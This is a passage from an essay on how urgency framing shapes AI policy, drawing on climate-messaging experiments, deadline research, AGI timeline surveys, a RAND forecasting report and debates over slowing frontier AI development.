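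Congressional attention had not faded by November, though Downs might have expected it to. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety group and cited the July breach as a reason. The FRONTIER Act may also become stronger. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

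The draft became stronger, whereas safety bills in California and New York became weaker as they advanced. But the election may explain the stronger draft better than the memory of a July breach does. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. New disclosures also kept the subject in the news through the autumn, which a single oil spill can't do.

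The fate of the FRONTIER Act will be worth comparing with that of the oil spill law. Both had sponsors and a draft before the accidents, and both ran into a dispute over state laws. The oil spill law took 17 months, so after five months without a new AI law, it is too soon to conclude that the incidents won't lead to one.

### Calling something an emergency

A speaker can also create urgency without an incident, by calling a danger an emergency or by giving it a date. Climate campaigners have tried both. Researchers have tested some of this language on the public, though the main studies did not involve politicians.

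In an experiment published in 2024, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 5,137 Americans about one of five randomly assigned terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not make people more concerned, or more willing to support climate policies, than "climate change" and "global warming" did. An earlier experiment by Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart also found little benefit from stronger terms in news coverage, and "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible.

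Changing one word is a weak test, because people already have opinions about the climate. In a much larger project, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and their colleagues tested 11 fuller messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the effects of climate change made the most people willing to share information on social media, raising the proportion by about 12 percentage points. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3 points.

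This suggests that alarm is better at prompting an easy, immediate act, while thinking about the future is slightly better at raising support for policy. The gains in policy support were small, however, and the alarming message differed from the letter in many ways besides urgency. Participants also never had to choose between a quick climate measure and a slow one, so the project measured how much action they wanted, not how far ahead they planned.

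Deadlines may affect that choice more directly. In several experiments reported in 2018, the marketing researchers Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee let people choose between a task with a smaller reward and one with a larger reward. More people chose the smaller reward when that offer seemed about to expire, even though the time limit made no practical difference. The effect was stronger among people who felt busy and weaker when the researchers drew attention to the rewards.

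Ministers are busy. If they behave like the participants, a minister might choose a takedown rule that parliament can pass only this week over a licensing regime that could wait until spring, even if the minister thinks licensing is more valuable. An adviser could counter this by presenting the benefits of the two policies side by side. But the result may not carry over to ministers, because the participants were making small choices for small rewards, and ministers have staff whose job is to keep track of longer-term priorities.

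A deadline can also cause trouble once it passes. After a United Nations climate report in 2018, campaigners often said that the world had 12 years to act. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in 2019 that once the deadline passed, people might decide that it was too late to act or that the warning had been false. They also feared that an approaching deadline would make drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from Earth, seem more acceptable. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but a politician who announces that dangerous AI will arrive in 2028 could face the same problems.

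### Which date for advanced AI?

An adviser can often make advanced AI seem near or distant by choosing what to forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that asking in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

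Two briefings could therefore cite the same survey accurately, one giving the date 2047 and the other 2116. Only the first date falls within a young minister's working life. This is mostly emphasis framing, because the dates answer different questions, but a minister who hears only one has no way of knowing that the survey also gave the other.

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 members of the Swedish public in 2024. About 41% expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment at some point, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Only 28% expected machines that could do every job as well as people, and they tended to place this more than 20 years away.

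The survey didn't measure policy preferences or vary the dates people read, so it can't show whether Swedes who expect superintelligence in five years would prefer different laws from those who expect it in thirty. Menon and Zhang's experiment varied the dates given for job losses, and an earlier date generally had no more effect than a later one. No published experiment appears to have varied the date given for the arrival of advanced AI, with policymakers or anyone else.

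### Early dates for safety, observed effects for jobs

Sarma and colleagues argue that a government doesn't need to settle on one date. For safety and security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so a government needs people who can test models before companies release them. If the danger comes later than expected, the government will have built its testing capacity too soon, but they consider that far less harmful than having none.

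Suppose a testing office takes three years to build and then costs €50 million a year to run. A government that waits until it sees a dangerous model will go three years without tests, whenever that model arrives. If tests would prevent an average of €200 million of harm a year, waiting allows €600 million of harm. A government that starts now wastes at most €350 million if the danger comes seven years after the office opens. On these invented figures, it should start now even if it thinks the later date is somewhat more likely.

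However, the answer depends on how much harm acting too early would do. Testing offices are fairly cheap, but strict rules for companies may do more harm if they come too soon. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that premature regulation can favour large firms over small ones and discourage useful research, and that warnings about unlikely disasters can justify almost any amount of spending. Their argument is therefore much stronger for building the ability to test models than for banning them. It also relies only on how long a testing office takes to build, not on an alarming forecast of when AI will become dangerous.

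For jobs, they say, governments can respond to measurable effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. But unemployment systems and retraining programmes take years to prepare, so governments have to build them in advance and can delay only their activation. The automatic benefits that some American legislators have proposed would work this way.

Sarma and colleagues admit that this approach to jobs assumes that disruption will unfold over years. That assumption is in tension with their advice on safety, since AI that arrives early enough to justify urgent testing could also replace workers quickly. They defend the difference by comparing the harm each mistake would do, but a worker who loses her income while officials wait for better data may not agree that waiting does less harm.

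They are also doubtful about automatic triggers based on what AI can do. AI systems have passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it, so it is best read as an argument to test and not as new evidence.)

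### An extra year or two

Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the earliest forecasts. A government could then give up on safeguards that take a long time to prepare, or it could try to delay dangerous AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating across the industry and cooperating between countries.

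A slowdown is urgent because it is most valuable before the dangerous systems exist, but its purpose is to give slower measures time to work. In the earlier example, a safeguard took four years to build and so missed a danger in year 2. Delaying the danger by one year would not be enough, but if a slowdown moved it to year 4 and the safeguard was ready by then, the safeguard would be worth 1.6 to the patient minister instead of −5.

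The impatient minister would still value that safeguard at −2.6 and would not build it, so under her the slowdown would only postpone the danger. The case for an extra year therefore depends heavily on whether governments would use it, and the slow progress of the American bills is not encouraging.

Hawley has a different objection. He has rejected proposals to let AI companies work together without breaking competition law, and told a Senate hearing that he wanted no more "colluding". If the leading companies, including the one Amodei runs, agree to slow down, they may also protect themselves from competitors. Outside evaluators could check whether a slowdown has a real safety purpose, but they couldn't remove the companies' commercial interest in it.

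Those who frame AI as a competition also object that American companies would lose their lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Amodei's proposal for international cooperation is meant to address this, but The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Trump has also said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

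Some politicians want more than a brief slowdown. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, adding that "it can’t wait until 2027". Her proposal is more urgent than Amodei's and meant to last longer, since a ban has no planned end.

The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. It included outside evaluation, the step companies could take soonest, but no agreement to slow down. The timing doesn't show that the essay influenced the accord, and the administration may have wanted a voluntary one anyway.

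Australia gives a rough idea of how much a year could matter. Its government learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026 and plans to introduce its AI law in 2027. Parliament then has to pass the law, and the new regulator has to hire people who can test the most advanced models, before it can stop anyone from releasing one.
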